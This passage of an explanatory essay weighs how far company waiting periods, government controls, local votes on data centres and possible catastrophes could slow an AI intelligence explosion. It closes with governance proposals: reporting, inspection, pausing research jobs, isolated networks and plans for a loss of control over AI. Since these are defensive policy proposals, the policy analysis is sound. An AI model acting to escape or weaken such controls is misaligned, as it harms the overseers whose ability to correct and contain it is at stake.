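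Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had forced it to. It says it used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. If a model normally took six months, adding six weeks each time would slow progress by about a fifth. A company improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before would still be improving them about 1.5 times as fast.

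The 14-day wait looks even weaker. The mathematician Olle Häggström called it hopelessly inadequate and imagined that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the dangerous level, in which case the waits would add 12 weeks in total. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving at 50 km/h instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) said 85 was a fairer figure than 50.

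Häggström is right about the size of the delay, but unlike other delays, a fixed wait matters more as progress gets faster. A two-week wait is trivial when a new model takes six months to build. If AI could otherwise build one in a month, the same wait would make each generation take 50% longer, and a 90-day wait would make it take four times as long.

A wait also sets a minimum length for each round of improvement, which by Ord's argument rules out infinite growth but still allows very fast growth. In Ord's terms, if each round brings a 30% gain, a 14-day wait allows a 900-fold gain in a year, while a 90-day wait allows only four rounds and a gain of less than threefold. These figures assume that nothing improves during the wait, but researchers and older models would go on working. A company might also improve a model in so many small steps that nobody could say when the wait should start.

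OpenAI's proposal, which came out within hours of Amodei's, was vaguer. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. They didn't say who would enforce it. One possible measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. But Pachocki admitted that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some of the gains from newer reasoning methods, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). If nobody can measure the cap, firms can't tell whether their rivals are complying, which is the problem inspection is supposed to solve.

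### What governments and voters did

The American government has shown it can take a model off the market overnight. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which went back on sale on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare (October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice, even though the executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement.

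In June, Trump's government restricted AI, and in September it mocked the idea of doing so. Neither position may be permanent. Controls on sales do little to slow the feedback loop, because a company can use a model for its own research without selling it to anyone. When customers stop using a model, they also free up chips for that research.

Voters pushed to limit the supply of data centres. On 3 November, they voted on 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reported. Voters' main concerns were electricity bills, water and pollution. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) describes politicians in both parties backing away from data centres while Trump kept supporting them.

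A town that refuses a data centre may only push it into the next county. If enough places refuse, companies will get new computing power later and pay more for it, which would slow the loop that runs through revenue and chips. The software loop is harder to slow this way, because it can run in data centres that already exist. Local votes would slow it mainly if it turns out to be limited by a shortage of chips for experiments.

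### Which catastrophes would stop progress

The exception "barring catastrophe" could be a large one, depending on the catastrophe. The one people in the industry discuss most is a war over Taiwan, where most of the world's most advanced chips are made. If the supply of AI chips stayed flat for two years instead of growing about 3.3-fold a year, companies would have about 9% of the computing power they had expected by then.

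A war that cut off the supply of new chips would severely disrupt the industry's plans, but it would probably only delay AI. Existing chips would keep working for years, and other countries would build factories as fast as they could. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would need no new chips, so it could happen even during the shortage, unless researchers ran out of compute for experiments. The war might also speed up some research, as World War II did when the United States built the first atomic bombs in about three years.

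A financial collapse would probably only delay AI development, since someone could buy the bankrupt companies' chips cheaply. A large nuclear war, or a pandemic that killed so many people that electricity grids and supply chains broke down, could stop it for decades. Either would stop it permanently only if civilisation never recovered.

A much smaller disaster might slow AI development more than the loss of the chip factories would, because it could change public opinion. Nobody died in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, yet it helped to turn the American public against nuclear power for a generation. An AI system that shut down hospitals for a week could turn the public against AI in the same way. Any slowdown that followed would be a human decision prompted by an accident, and it's unclear whether someone who says "barring catastrophe" means to exclude that.

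### Preparing in advance

Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare before an intelligence explosion starts, because it would move faster than governments can normally make policy. They first want governments to be able to see what is happening. Companies use their best models internally before anyone outside hears of them, and current reporting laws either don't cover this use or don't specify what companies must report.

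Under one proposal, companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Those figures would help economists estimate r, which they now guess from published papers. Companies would also report safety incidents and explain how they decide to give AI more of the work. Independent evaluators might test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the company, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants.

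The next proposals are about control. Governments could make further development conditional on good monitoring, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They could work with data centres on ways to pause particular research jobs without shutting everything down. They could also require companies to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection. For agreements between countries, Chan and colleagues recommend developing means of verification now, sharing information about incidents, and running war games. They also recommend that countries make clear whether and how they would deter each other from scaling up automated research. This is risky, because a threat meant to prevent a race could start a conflict.

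They also assume prevention might fail. Governments would need emergency plans for mass job losses or a loss of control over AI, better defences against engineered diseases, and safe ways to speed up their own decisions with AI. Courts, legislatures and citizens would need access to good AI too, so that whoever controls the best systems can't outthink everyone else.

Many of these measures would have to work despite the competition that makes them necessary. Reporting rules are the easiest to adopt, since they place little burden on a company and give no advantage to a rival that also has to report. Limits on speed are much harder to adopt, and Chan and colleagues warn that even if such limits work, a government with the power to slow AI research could use it against every company except the one it favours.
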